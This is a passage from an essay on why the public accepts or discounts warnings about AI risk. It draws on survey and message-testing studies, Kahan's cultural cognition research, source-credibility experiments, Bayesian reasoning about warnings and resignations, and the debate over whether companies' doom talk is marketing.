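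A larger German survey, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also found that benefit (+0.710) carried more weight than risk (−0.504). According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), academic AI experts gave risk even less weight, relative to benefit, than the public did.

### Dangers that resemble science fiction

In the Germany–China comparison, German participants rated the risk of AI that "destroys humanity" at −21, on the safe side of neutral, but rated the risk of AI knowing their secrets at +67. Chinese participants rated the destruction of humanity at +14 and misuse by criminals at +100, the maximum. Only about a dozen people in each country rated any one statement, so these figures may be flukes. But participants were asked how risky each outcome would be for them if it came true, and hardly anyone can think the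 end of humanity would be fairly safe. Perhaps some let its improbability influence their answer (the Germans thought it very unlikely, at −54) or did not take the question seriously.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest that people engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Most people know the idea from films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, so a scientist's warning about something similar can sound like another story in which heroes defeat killer robots, however horrible the real event would be. The researchers add that people avoid reminders of death and underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI feels unrealistic.

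The television film *The Day After* influenced American opinion in 1983, although nobody had experienced a full-scale nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this apparent counterexample by pointing out that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Those pictures and memories helped people imagine a larger war.

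This account is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect warnings about AI. They also explain the strong public response to news of suicides linked to chatbots with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. But *The Terminator* also comes to mind easily, so the same habit could make an AI takeover seem more likely. The effect of a film may depend on whether people treat it as a prediction or as a story, which the researchers did not test.

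### What makes people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues also compared warnings about AI directly, to find which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 American adults who took part saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the strongest and weakest in each set.

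On average, messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk did worst. According to the study's main text, existential risk messages came last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract overstates this result by putting them last in every group.

Because participants had to choose between messages, one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. Each theme also had only three messages, a small sample of what could be written about it. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Better messages about extinction might have scored higher.

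The researchers work for two campaigning organisations, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But after surveys that June, Seismic had already picked jobs and relationships as promising campaign themes, and the message test supported that choice.

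Wanting to act on a warning is also different from believing it. For example, a parent may sign a petition about chatbots for children just because it asks for so little. Even the result for jobs is hard to interpret, because people in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The low score for existential risk does fit evidence, reported by the Zurich research initiative DIZH, that people worry more about AI's immediate harms than about extinction.

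### Whether a worse forecast wins more support

Price argued that a bigger potential loss lowers the bar for taking precautions. If so, people who hear a more severe forecast should be more willing to support precautions. Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026), in *The limits of alarm*, tested this with climate change in Spain. In April 2024, they showed each of 3,019 people one of six graphs of global temperature up to 2100. The mildest showed warming of 1.5°C and came with a forecast of 15 per cent more extreme weather events. The most severe showed 4°C, with a 200 per cent increase. Participants then rated their support for state spending on policies such as renewable energy plants and subsidies for electric cars, and for higher taxes to pay for them.

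People who saw the worst forecast did not support the policies significantly more than those who saw the mildest. Left-wing and right-wing participants did not differ significantly in how they reacted, although left-wing participants supported the policies more throughout.

A second experiment, with 3,997 people in May and June 2025, kept the warming at 2.5°C and varied the kind of disaster. Some participants read that floods, torrential rain, wildfires, heatwaves or droughts would become more likely, while a control group read about none. Naming a disaster did not reliably raise support. Mentioning wildfires or droughts had some effect, but in inconsistent directions.

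These experiments measured support for policies, so some participants may have believed the worst forecast without changing their views on policy. The researchers acknowledge that the year 2100 may also have seemed too distant to matter. Only 2 per cent of the Spanish respondents denied that the climate was changing, and most of the others had probably heard many such warnings before. Support for renewable energy was already high, which left little room for a rise. Support for higher taxes was only moderate, but the worse forecasts did not significantly raise that either.

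## How group values shape belief in a warning

In the Spanish climate experiments, left-wing participants supported the policies more than right-wing participants did. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed an explanation for such differences in *Risk and Culture* (1982), arguing that people notice the dangers that fit their idea of a good society. Someone who blames big business for inequality will readily believe that a factory is poisoning a river, because that would justify restraining the factory, while someone who admires business is more likely to doubt it for the same reason.

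Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues developed a testable version of this idea called cultural cognition, the theory that people form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they belong to. If the theory is right, even a competent and honest speaker may fail to convince listeners who would fall out with their group by agreeing.

### Measuring values

Douglas had sorted ways of life along two dimensions. One was how far rank, sex, age or family decides what a person may do. The other was how far people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves.

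Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, built the first survey measures around 1990, with a separate scale for each outlook. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, objected that one person could score high on both the hierarchy and egalitarianism scales. The theory makes no clear prediction about someone who holds opposite values at once. Kahan's group replaced Dake's scales with two, each running from one value to its opposite.

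| Scale | A statement from one end | A statement from the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy–egalitarianism | "The women's rights movement has gone too far" | "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society" |
| Individualism–communitarianism | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met" |

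The full questionnaire has 30 statements, and a later short version has 12. People rate their agreement with each, for example from 1 to 6. The researchers reverse the answers to statements from one end of each scale, so that a strong individualist who gives the statement about interference a 6 and the one about basic needs a 1 scores 6 on both. In American samples, the answers within each scale correlate well enough for researchers to treat them as a measure of one thing.

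The Cultural Cognition Project (2011), Kahan's research group, uses the two scores to place each person on a map with four quadrants. Most of the group's findings concern people in two opposite quadrants, the hierarchical individualists and the egalitarian communitarians. Kahan's example of a hierarchical individualist is the Marlboro Man, the cowboy in the cigarette advertisements. He resents outsiders who interfere with his ranch, but expects his ranch hands, wife and children to keep to their roles. He may not worry about the methane from his cattle, but still think that sexual misconduct endangers society. The theory therefore expects each group to have fears of its own.

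### Why accepting a risk can be costly

Douglas and Wildavsky thought that people hold certain beliefs about risk because those beliefs help to preserve their way of life. Social scientists distrust such explanations because they seem to treat a society as having purposes. Kahan instead proposed a cause in individual psychology, which he called identity-protective cognition.

People get practical help, status and self-respect from the groups they belong to. Accepting that a risk is real can threaten these by setting a person against friends who reject the claim, or by discrediting an activity on which the group's reputation depends. A rancher who decides that cattle are overheating the planet will not change the climate by thinking so, but he may lose the respect of neighbours who raise cattle for a living. Kahan argues that people unconsciously avoid such losses by judging the unwelcome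 evidence to be weak, so their disbelief is sincere.

A survey of 1,800 Americans gave some support to this account. White men generally see less environmental danger than women and non-white people do, even when researchers control for income, education and political ideology. Kahan's group expected hierarchical white men to account for the difference, because in communities with hierarchical values these men tend to hold positions of power in industry and government, and environmental warnings imply that people in those positions are at fault. Once the researchers controlled for worldviews, hierarchical white men explained the whole gap. Hierarchical women were much less dismissive of the risks, which is hard to explain if hierarchical values simply make people calmer about pollution.

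A survey cannot show whether people's values or their beliefs about a risk came first, though. Someone who thinks pollution is harmless may come to prefer politicians who leave industry alone, and later adopt the rest of their outlook. Kahan's group ran experiments to test whether values affect how people take in a warning.

### How balanced information divided people

In the 2000s, about 80 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2009) took advantage of this unfamiliarity in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, a study of 1,862 Americans. Some participants received no information, while others read a balanced account of the technology's possible risks and benefits.

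Without information, 61 per cent of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought that the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who read the balanced account, the figures were 86 per cent and 23 per cent respectively, so reading the same few paragraphs had produced a gap of 63 percentage points. These percentages are a statistical model's estimates for people in opposite corners of the map. They exaggerate the division in the public as a whole, because many people are nearer the middle.

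The experiment also counted against the familiarity hypothesis. Earlier polls had found that the few people who knew about nanotechnology liked it, so some observers expected support to grow as the rest of the public learned more. Kahan's group noticed that these well-informed people were also relaxed about nuclear power, mad cow disease, genetically modified food and guns. Learning about nanotechnology probably didn't make them less afraid of guns. It is more likely that hierarchical individualists seek out news of technologies they are already inclined to like.

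### Who counts as an expert

Laypeople who cannot test a warning may try to find out whether experts agree with it. In 2011, Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman published an experiment on how people decide who is an expert. They asked participants to imagine that a friend was about to buy a book on climate change, nuclear power or carrying concealed handguns. The friend wanted to know whether the book's author was a "knowledgeable and trustworthy expert".

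Participants saw the author's photograph and curriculum vitae. He had a doctorate from one leading university, taught at another and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read an extract from his book in which he described the risk as either high or low. On nuclear waste, for example, the same professor of nuclear engineering argued either that deep burial was safe or that nobody could guarantee the rock would stay stable.

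Kahan reports that participants were "overwhelmingly more likely" to call a scientist an expert when he took the position that suited their values, even though his qualifications stayed the same. If people spend years discounting experts who disagree with them, they will end up with different ideas of what most scientists think. A survey by the same researchers found such differences on climate change, nuclear waste and gun control. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians both tended to misjudge where scientific opinion stood when a National Academy of Sciences report contradicted the view that suited their values.

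Announcing what share of experts agree may therefore not settle an argument, because the audience may disagree about who the experts are. Professional qualifications should be good evidence of competence, but these participants seem to have judged an expert's competence partly by the conclusion the expert reached.

### Vaccines and their advocates

In an experiment published in 2010, Kahan, Braman and three colleagues studied how a speaker's apparent values affected 1,500 Americans' views of the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a common sexually transmitted infection that causes nearly all cervical cancer. American health officials recommended vaccinating girls by age 12, and many states considered requiring the vaccine for school attendance. Opponents said it might have harmful side effects and would encourage unprotected sex.

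One group of participants read nothing about the vaccine. Another read arguments for and against it, with no names attached. A third read the same arguments from invented university experts. To give each expert recognisable values, the researchers combined photographs with lists of made-up books, and checked in advance that people guessed the values correctly. One expert had written *The War on American Manhood* and another *People Before Profit!*

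Hierarchical individualists were more worried about the vaccine than egalitarian communitarians, even without reading anything. The two groups usually take the opposite positions on environmental risks. Kahan had expected this reversal because hierarchs associated the vaccine with premarital sex and individualists associated it with government compulsion.

Reading the anonymous arguments widened the gap between the groups. It widened further when the arguments came from the experts people would expect to make them, with one who seemed hierarchical and individualist attacking the vaccine and one who seemed egalitarian and communitarian defending it. When the experts swapped arguments, the gap shrank, and Kahan reports that individualists and communitarians switched positions. The gap was also smaller when experts with similar values argued on both sides. Across all the conditions, the share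 of each group that thought the vaccine safe ranged from 47 to 71 per cent, so values and advocates mattered a good deal, but no group was close to unanimous.

The experiment suggests that a warning gains the most credibility from a speaker the doubters expected to disagree with it, but it does not show that such speakers are easy to find. Real experts, unlike the invented ones in the experiment, also have histories, and a conservative who endorses a liberal cause may quickly lose the reputation that made the endorsement persuasive.

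The HPV vaccine did not have to become political. Kahan has compared it with the vaccine for hepatitis B, another virus that spreads through sex and can cause cancer. American health authorities recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991, and many states later required it for school or day care without a comparable national argument. Most parents heard about it from a doctor. Merck, which makes the HPV vaccine, first won approval for girls and women only, in 2006, and promptly lobbied states to make it compulsory. Many parents therefore learned about the HPV vaccine from news reports of a fight between religious conservatives and women's health groups. In Texas, the governor ordered compulsory vaccination and the legislature overrode him.

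Kahan argues that a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer need not cause a political dispute, and that the HPV vaccine did because of how the public first heard about it. The comparison with the hepatitis B vaccine is suggestive, but it involves only two vaccines, which differed in other ways. Doctors can give a baby the hepatitis B vaccine without anyone mentioning sex, which is harder when giving the HPV vaccine to a girl of 11 or 12. American politics had also become more partisan by 2006. The experiment cannot settle the question because it took place after the dispute had become public, so even participants who read nothing could have known which side their group was on.

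Other technologies have not caused such disputes. In *Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge—and Ignorance*, Kahan charts the risk perceptions of 1,800 Americans in 2014 against their politics, and only some of the risks divide left from right. He has repeatedly insisted in posts for the Cultural Cognition Project that genetically modified food does not divide Americans politically, although it frightens many of them. His *What is the "science of science communication"?* traces the disputes that do occur to individual freedom and cultural variety, which no free society would want to abolish. The practical question is how to keep beliefs about facts from becoming signs of group membership.

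### Changing the remedy

If people reject a warning because they dislike the remedy it implies, they should accept the same evidence more easily when it comes with a different remedy. Kahan's group first tested this with an invented newspaper article about a panel of climate scientists. In both versions of the article, the panel reported that the earth was warming, that people were the cause and that the consequences could be catastrophic. The panel recommended stricter pollution controls in one version, and more nuclear power with fewer restrictions on building plants in the other.

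Hierarchs and individualists were significantly more likely to believe the panel's findings when it recommended nuclear power. The choice of remedy has no logical bearing on whether the planet is warming, but a panel that favours nuclear power is less likely to consist of environmental campaigners, so a suspicious reader had a legitimate reason to trust it more.

A later experiment, reported in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015), separated the evidence from the remedy more clearly. The working paper, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, gives the sample as 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Participants all judged the same scientific study of climate change, but first they read a separate news article. Some read about scientists who wanted tighter limits on carbon dioxide, and others read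 about scientists who wanted research into geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight away from the earth. A control group read about something unrelated.

People with opposing values disagreed less about whether the study was sound when they had read about geoengineering. Kahan argues that geoengineering makes climate change look like a problem for human ingenuity to solve, which suits people who admire industry, while limits on emissions make industry look like the culprit. He says communication has two channels, one for the information and one for what it seems to imply about people like the listener.

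Both experiments measured belief shortly after people read a page or two. Outside a laboratory, opponents would soon attack the new remedy as well. A speaker who picks a remedy to please the audience also risks supporting the wrong one, since the policy that appeals most to a hierarchical individualist may do little about the danger.

### How much values explain

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, thought researchers had greatly oversold cultural theory. In *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998), he reported that in mostly European studies, worldviews explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in how people rated risks. Some researchers blamed unreliable questionnaires, but correcting for that raised the figure only to 7 per cent. He added that the psychometric approach, which relies on qualities such as dread, consistently explained more.

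These percentages are easier to interpret as correlations. The square root of 0.05 gives a correlation of about 0.22, so a person one standard deviation more egalitarian than average would be expected to see a risk as about 0.22 standard deviations higher than average. That difference would be hard to notice in a single conversation.

Sjöberg also gave Dake's original questions to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. More than half of the correlations between their worldviews and their concerns about society were statistically significant, and the pattern resembled Dake's, so cultural values had some connection with what worried people. But an ordinary scale of liberal and conservative opinions produced almost the same pattern. Across 36 concerns, from the national debt to nuclear energy, the individualism and liberalism results were almost exact opposites (a correlation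 of −0.98).

Kahan agreed that Dake's scales were poor, so he replaced them. He reported a far better result with the new scales. *Prediction vs. Inference* (2013) quotes him as saying that worldviews explained 45 per cent of the variation in one perception of risk, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.67. The Cultural Cognition Project also says that the two scales explain more than political ideology or party does.

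The choice of hazard probably explains some of the gap between 5 and 45 per cent. Values should predict opinions about climate change, which divides Americans along political lines, much better than opinions about household wiring. Sjöberg's low average is a fair objection to the claim that culture explains fear in general, but Kahan's high figure supports the narrower claim that it does so in disputes that have already become cultural.

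In 2016, the psychologist Sander van der Linden similarly argued that the concept of cultural cognition describes why Americans with opposing politics disagree about a limited number of contested risks, and is not really a theory of culture or cognition. The wording of the scales partly supports this criticism. One item reads "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money". People who agree with that already oppose regulation, the usual response to environmental risks, so it is not surprising that they tend to play those risks down.

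Kahan generally answers conceptual objections pragmatically. He treats the two scales as tools for detecting a disposition that nobody can observe directly, and cares more about whether they predict beliefs than whether they capture the essence of a culture. Douglas herself told him the questions had an "American feel". He agreed they would probably work badly in other countries, but saw no reason why a Swede should react to a statement about "welfare cheats" as an American would. Researchers elsewhere would need to write their own questions.

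If that defence is right, and each country needs its own questions and each dispute has its own history, cultural cognition can explain a division more easily than it can predict one. Kahan's theory concerns disagreement among people in the same country. It is separate from research that compares whole countries, such as *Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World*, which found that people in more individualistic countries perceived less risk.

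### Loyalty or prior belief

Another problem with the experiments is that people with no loyalty to any group could produce much the same results. The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that studies of this kind often confuse political motives with prior beliefs. A reasonable person who is confident of something should be wary of a source who denies it.

The experiment on expertise shows how this could happen. Suppose a man is 95 per cent sure that buried nuclear waste is safe. He thinks a well-qualified professor has an 80 per cent chance of being a real expert. He assumes real experts are right about such questions 90 per cent of the time, and other people 50 per cent.

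If the professor calls the waste safe, the man's estimate that the professor is a real expert rises to 87 per cent under Bayes' rule. If the professor calls it dangerous, the estimate falls to 53 per cent. By the same calculation, a woman who is 95 per cent sure that the waste is dangerous will trust the professor's expertise more if he calls it dangerous and less if he calls it safe. Both people would look strongly biased in the data, although neither cared what any group thought.

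Kahan tried to separate prior belief from motivated reasoning. In his account, a prior belief is a starting point, while motivated reasoning changes how much weight a person gives to new evidence. Someone with a firm opinion can still admit that a study counts against it. This distinction works better for a table of figures than for judging an author, because what an author says is evidence of how much he knows.

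Kahan can answer this objection better with nanotechnology, since most participants had no opinion of it. But they may have had opinions about new technologies, chemical companies or government inspectors, and could reasonably have applied those. The geoengineering experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the articles at random. The groups should therefore have started with the same beliefs about climate change on average, yet they judged the study differently, which prior beliefs alone do not easily explain.

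Kahan is best known for claiming that people who are good with numbers use their skill to defend their side. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed participants a table of results from an imaginary skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the cream** | 223 | 75 |
| **Did not use the cream** | 107 | 21 |

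The correct way to judge the cream is to compare proportions. About 75 per cent of the people who used it improved, compared with 84 per cent of those who did not use it, so the cream apparently did harm. It seems to work at first glance because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers labelled as results from cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns.

Kahan and colleagues found that numerate people usually read a table of skin cream results correctly. With a table on gun control and crime, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the political gap was wider among them than among less numerate people. If that is right, teaching people more mathematics could make disputes over risk worse, and this would be strong evidence against the deficit model, which attributes those disputes to a lack of knowledge.

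Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, with methods registered in advance, and did not find convincing evidence that numerate people were more biased. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand also found that apparent links between reasoning skill and political bias can weaken or vanish once researchers account for prior beliefs. These results undermine the claim that skill makes bias worse, but people of all abilities may still go easier on evidence they like.

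### What the theory predicts for AI

An AI warning gives people conflicting cues about which group's values it fits. Like a warning about pollution, it usually implies that the government should restrain a profitable industry, but many of the people who give it are rich executives from that industry. The theory suggests how people in the two opposite corners of Kahan's map would react to several features of a warning.

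| Feature of the warning | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians |
|---|---|---|
| It calls for government limits on companies | Less inclined to believe it | More inclined to believe it |
| It accuses companies of recklessness | Less inclined | More inclined |
| A successful executive gives it | More inclined | Less inclined |
| Its remedy is better technology or a stronger national defence | More inclined | Less inclined |

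When an executive calls for regulation, the first and third rows give opposite predictions, and the theory provides no way to tell which is stronger. Someone explaining the division afterwards can choose the row that fits, but a forecaster would have had to guess.

Few researchers have applied Kahan's scales to AI directly. The clearest example is *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021. It adapted four of Kahan's questions on individualism and four on egalitarianism, and added measures of risk aversion and general scepticism about technology. Participants gave their views on AI in general and on three uses from a list of six that included policing, medicine and weapons.

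Individualists were more favourable to AI, as they are to many technologies. Egalitarians were too, although they tend to be warier of other new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped machines would treat people more equally than human institutions do. By then, many AI developers were worried that automated decisions would instead discriminate.

Values mattered more for opinions about controlling AI than for opinions about using it. Adding the direct influence of all four values to the researchers' statistical model raised the share of variation it explained in support for government regulation from 8 to 20 per cent. For support for using AI, the share rose only from 46 to 47 per cent, because the model already accounted for how much benefit people expected. Some of the improvement on regulation may come from overlap between the questions. One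 question about scepticism asked whether people were worried about "where all this technology is leading", which is close to asking for their opinion of AI.

The survey predates ChatGPT and did not ask about extinction. Other research is relevant but does not settle the question. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used cultural theory to interpret a survey of 5,255 Americans, but grouped respondents by their views on AI risks, not by their scores on Kahan's scales. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, linked concern about AI to trust in science and to whether people preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. Those preferences are values of a sort, but they concern technology and are little guide to which group a person identifies with.

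In 2021, conservatives seemed more nervous about AI than liberals. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found them more hesitant to use it but less supportive of government regulation of it. Five experiments in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* also linked conservatism to less trust in AI, apparently because conservatives saw more risk in it. By September 2026 the pattern had reversed, at least for worry about extinction, which was 17 percentage points more common among liberals than conservatives in YouGov's survey.

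The questions differ, since a person can distrust a computer's medical diagnosis without expecting AI to kill everyone. But people's basic values do not usually change in five years, so if the reversal is real, AI's political meaning must have changed instead. In 2021, people may have associated AI with an unsettling change to familiar ways of doing things, while by 2026 they associated it with powerful companies and a president who dismissed the danger. Kahan's theory allows for such changes because it treats the meaning of a risk as a product of history, but it could not have predicted when they would happen or in which direction.

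The new gap partly resembles the nanotechnology experiment, in which two groups agreed until they learned more. In that experiment, the groups then moved in opposite directions, but on AI only liberals moved much. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers still described AI as "not a polarized issue" based on an October 2025 survey, although they found that the parties differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind.

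Two earlier findings also fit the theory badly. First, Engagious's message citing Altman, Amodei and Musk did better with liberals than with conservatives. If people trust speakers who seem to share their values, a message citing three wealthy businessmen should have done better with individualists. Perhaps the listeners cared more about what the message implied than about who was speaking, or perhaps conservatives think of technology executives as liberals. Second, most voters in both parties want strict rules such as an off switch, and Republicans who want these rules have little reason to avoid them by denying the danger.

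A simpler explanation for the gap is that people follow their own party's leaders, including Trump. Party loyalty could produce the same poll results even if hierarchy and individualism had no effect. Researchers could compare the two explanations by asking people Kahan's questions and which party they support, and by varying the proposed remedy while keeping the warning the same. If values matter independently, hierarchical individualists should believe the warning more readily when the remedy is a defence programme than when it is licences, whichever party they vote for.

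Views on AI may become more politically divided. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues, who found that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divides. They thought politicians could easily exploit this tendency. The history of the HPV vaccine suggests that it matters who people first hear from. People who hear about a danger from advocates on both sides of politics can still treat it as a question of fact, but those who first hear of it as the other party's cause have a reason to reject it before looking at the evidence.

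## Suspicion that companies warn for profit or favourable regulation

The best-known warnings about AI come from people who build it or used to. Listeners of any political leaning may wonder what these people stand to gain. Psychologists have studied such suspicion since at least the 1940s, and economists have long asked what companies stand to gain when they want the government to regulate them.

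### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview in which a criminal or a prosecutor argued for giving the courts more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly draws the usual lesson that people trust speakers who have nothing to gain. But the criminal also had something to lose from stronger courts, and that may have helped him more than having nothing to gain.

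Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked for the reasoning behind such results. As Wood (1978) explained in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, their participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. A quick clean-up could put the company in financial trouble, while a slow one could ruin the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of the quick clean-up. The researchers varied whether he had past links to industry or to environmental interests, and whether he spoke either to company workers or to a group of environmentalists and business people who relied on tourism.

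If the lawyer had environmental links, participants expected him to see the facts in a slanted way, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. If he was speaking to environmentalists, they expected him to say what the audience wanted to hear, which the researchers called a reporting bias. In both cases he was less persuasive than when he defied the expectation, in the first because participants thought he was sincere but had a distorted view of the problem, and in the second because they thought he was insincere.

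Both doubts arise about AI. An executive who is about to sell shares may have a reporting bias. A researcher who joined a company because he feared AI, and has since worked among people who share that fear, may have a knowledge bias even if he is sincere.

The effect is not fully reliable. Wood noted that several studies had failed to produce it. In one of them, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was no less persuasive than one about whom they had no expectations. She also suspected that the effect weakens when the speaker's position is very far from the listener's. A listener who finds the idea of human extinction by software absurd may decide that even a speaker who lost his job for warning about it is odd, rather than forced by the facts to say it.

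Surveys agree with the experiments. In *The determinants of trust and credibility in environmental risk communication*, Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997) found that people's trust in a source depended on whether they saw it as knowledgeable, open and honest, and concerned about others. They concluded that defying a negative stereotype was key to gaining trust. A company that people assume cares only about money should therefore gain trust by admitting a danger. But repeated warnings stop being surprising. Anthropic has presented itself for years as the AI company most worried about safety, so people now expect warnings from it.

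Listeners can also allow for a bias without ignoring the speaker. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked people to value hypothetical used cars using estimates from friends of the buyer, friends of the seller and neutral parties. Sources who knew more about cars had more influence. A car buyer can subtract a few hundred dollars from the estimate of the seller's friend and compare the result with the published guide price. Listeners have no similar reference for the chance of an AI catastrophe, so those who suspect exaggeration have to guess how much to allow for it.

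### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule, which the first section applied to a company's warning, can also compare warnings from different speakers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a technology is gravely dangerous. The company that sells it has an 80 per cent chance of warning the public if the technology is dangerous and a 60 per cent chance if it is not, because warnings bring publicity either way. An employee has a 30 per cent chance of resigning in protest if the technology is dangerous and a 5 per cent chance if it is not.

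It may help to imagine 1,000 such technologies, of which 200 are dangerous.

| | Dangerous technologies (200) | Safe technologies (800) | Chance of danger, given the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The company warns** | 160 | 480 | 160 out of 640, or 25% |
| **The employee resigns** | 60 | 40 | 60 out of 100, or 60% |

The company's warning raises the listener's estimate that the danger is real from 20 to 25 per cent, and the employee's resignation raises it to 60 per cent. The company is more likely than the employee to speak up about a real danger, but it also speaks up about most of the unreal ones. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely each is to speak up when the danger is real than when it isn't, which is 1.33 for the company and 6 for the employee.

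The employee's ratio is high because resigning is a costly signal, an act that supports a claim because its cost would probably deter anyone who didn't believe the claim. A well-paid engineer has little reason to give up her salary over a danger she thinks is imaginary.

With the same numbers, a company would stay silent about 40 of the dangerous technologies and 320 of the safe ones, so its silence should lower the listener's estimate to 11 per cent. A warning would be evidence of safety only if companies warned more often about safe products than about dangerous ones, and it is hard to see why they would. The tobacco industry, for example, denied for decades that smoking caused cancer.

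The calculation for the employee wrongly assumes that the listener chose one employee in advance and waited to see what she did. People hear about an employee because she resigned, and AI companies have thousands of employees who did not.

Suppose 5,000 people work in the industry. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in protest if the danger is not real and a 6 in 1,000 chance if it is, which keeps the ratio at 6. Even if there is no danger, the chance that at least one person resigns is above 99 per cent. News that somebody has resigned is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and the listener's estimate should stay at about 20 per cent.

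The number of resignations would still be informative. On these assumptions, about five people would resign if the danger were imaginary and about 30 if it were real. The listener should become less worried if fewer than 14 people resign and more worried if more than 14 do.

Nobody knows the real rates, and one resignation may prompt others, so a count is less informative than this suggests. A resignation is more informative if it comes from a small group the listener could have named beforehand, such as the heads of safety teams, than if it comes from anyone in a large workforce. The views of those who stay also matter, because they help show whether the person who left was unusual.

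### When danger advertises the product

In most industries, a company that talked about how deadly its product was would lose customers. The historian Richard Popp found that airlines in the 1930s already had unwritten rules against hinting at danger in advertisements (cited in Gioino, 2026, *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*). They avoided pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work because they might make readers think of a crash.

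A warning about AI can also promote the product, even if the speaker intends only to warn, because some of AI's dangers come from being good at the things customers pay for. An aeroplane crash, by contrast, is a failure to do what customers pay for. An AI system that can break into any computer network can presumably also find the flaws in a client's software.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype. His main targets were academics and journalists who accepted companies' extravagant claims about their products and only changed the tone from excited to frightened. Critics have since made a similar complaint about the companies themselves.

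Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of doom helps to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it to, though he accepts that the risks can be real. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, was responding to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio answered that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". He reasons that investors in the most valuable companies in history expect the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species.

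In his letter *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, blames much of the hype about danger, such as comparisons with nuclear weapons, on leading companies that want their technology to seem extraordinarily powerful. He also says that people are sometimes tempted to spread fear so that governments will pass laws against competing products. Ng's business depends on people wanting to learn about AI, so he has an interest in their not being afraid of it. Neither this interest nor Amodei's financial interest in Anthropic is evidence that their claims are false.

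Ng's letter also contains some of the best evidence against his explanation. He says that talk of danger has done "real damage" to trust in AI, and he worries that public hostility will slow adoption, block data centres and lead to restrictive laws. He cites a survey by the publicity firm Edelman in which 49 per cent of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and only 17 per cent embraced it. Companies usually stop marketing campaigns that backfire, so it is hard to explain the continued warnings as marketing. Amodei denies that warnings caused the hostility. Gioino reports that Amodei blames the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised, such as cures for diseases.

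AI companies' advertisements do not look much like doom marketing either. Serazio studied more than 70 commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. The commercials show people using AI to organize a book club or write a eulogy. Presumably the companies think ordinary customers want help with their chores rather than warnings about extinction. Investors may be a different audience, and the hype charge is more plausible for them because a company's valuation depends on how powerful people think its future products will be.

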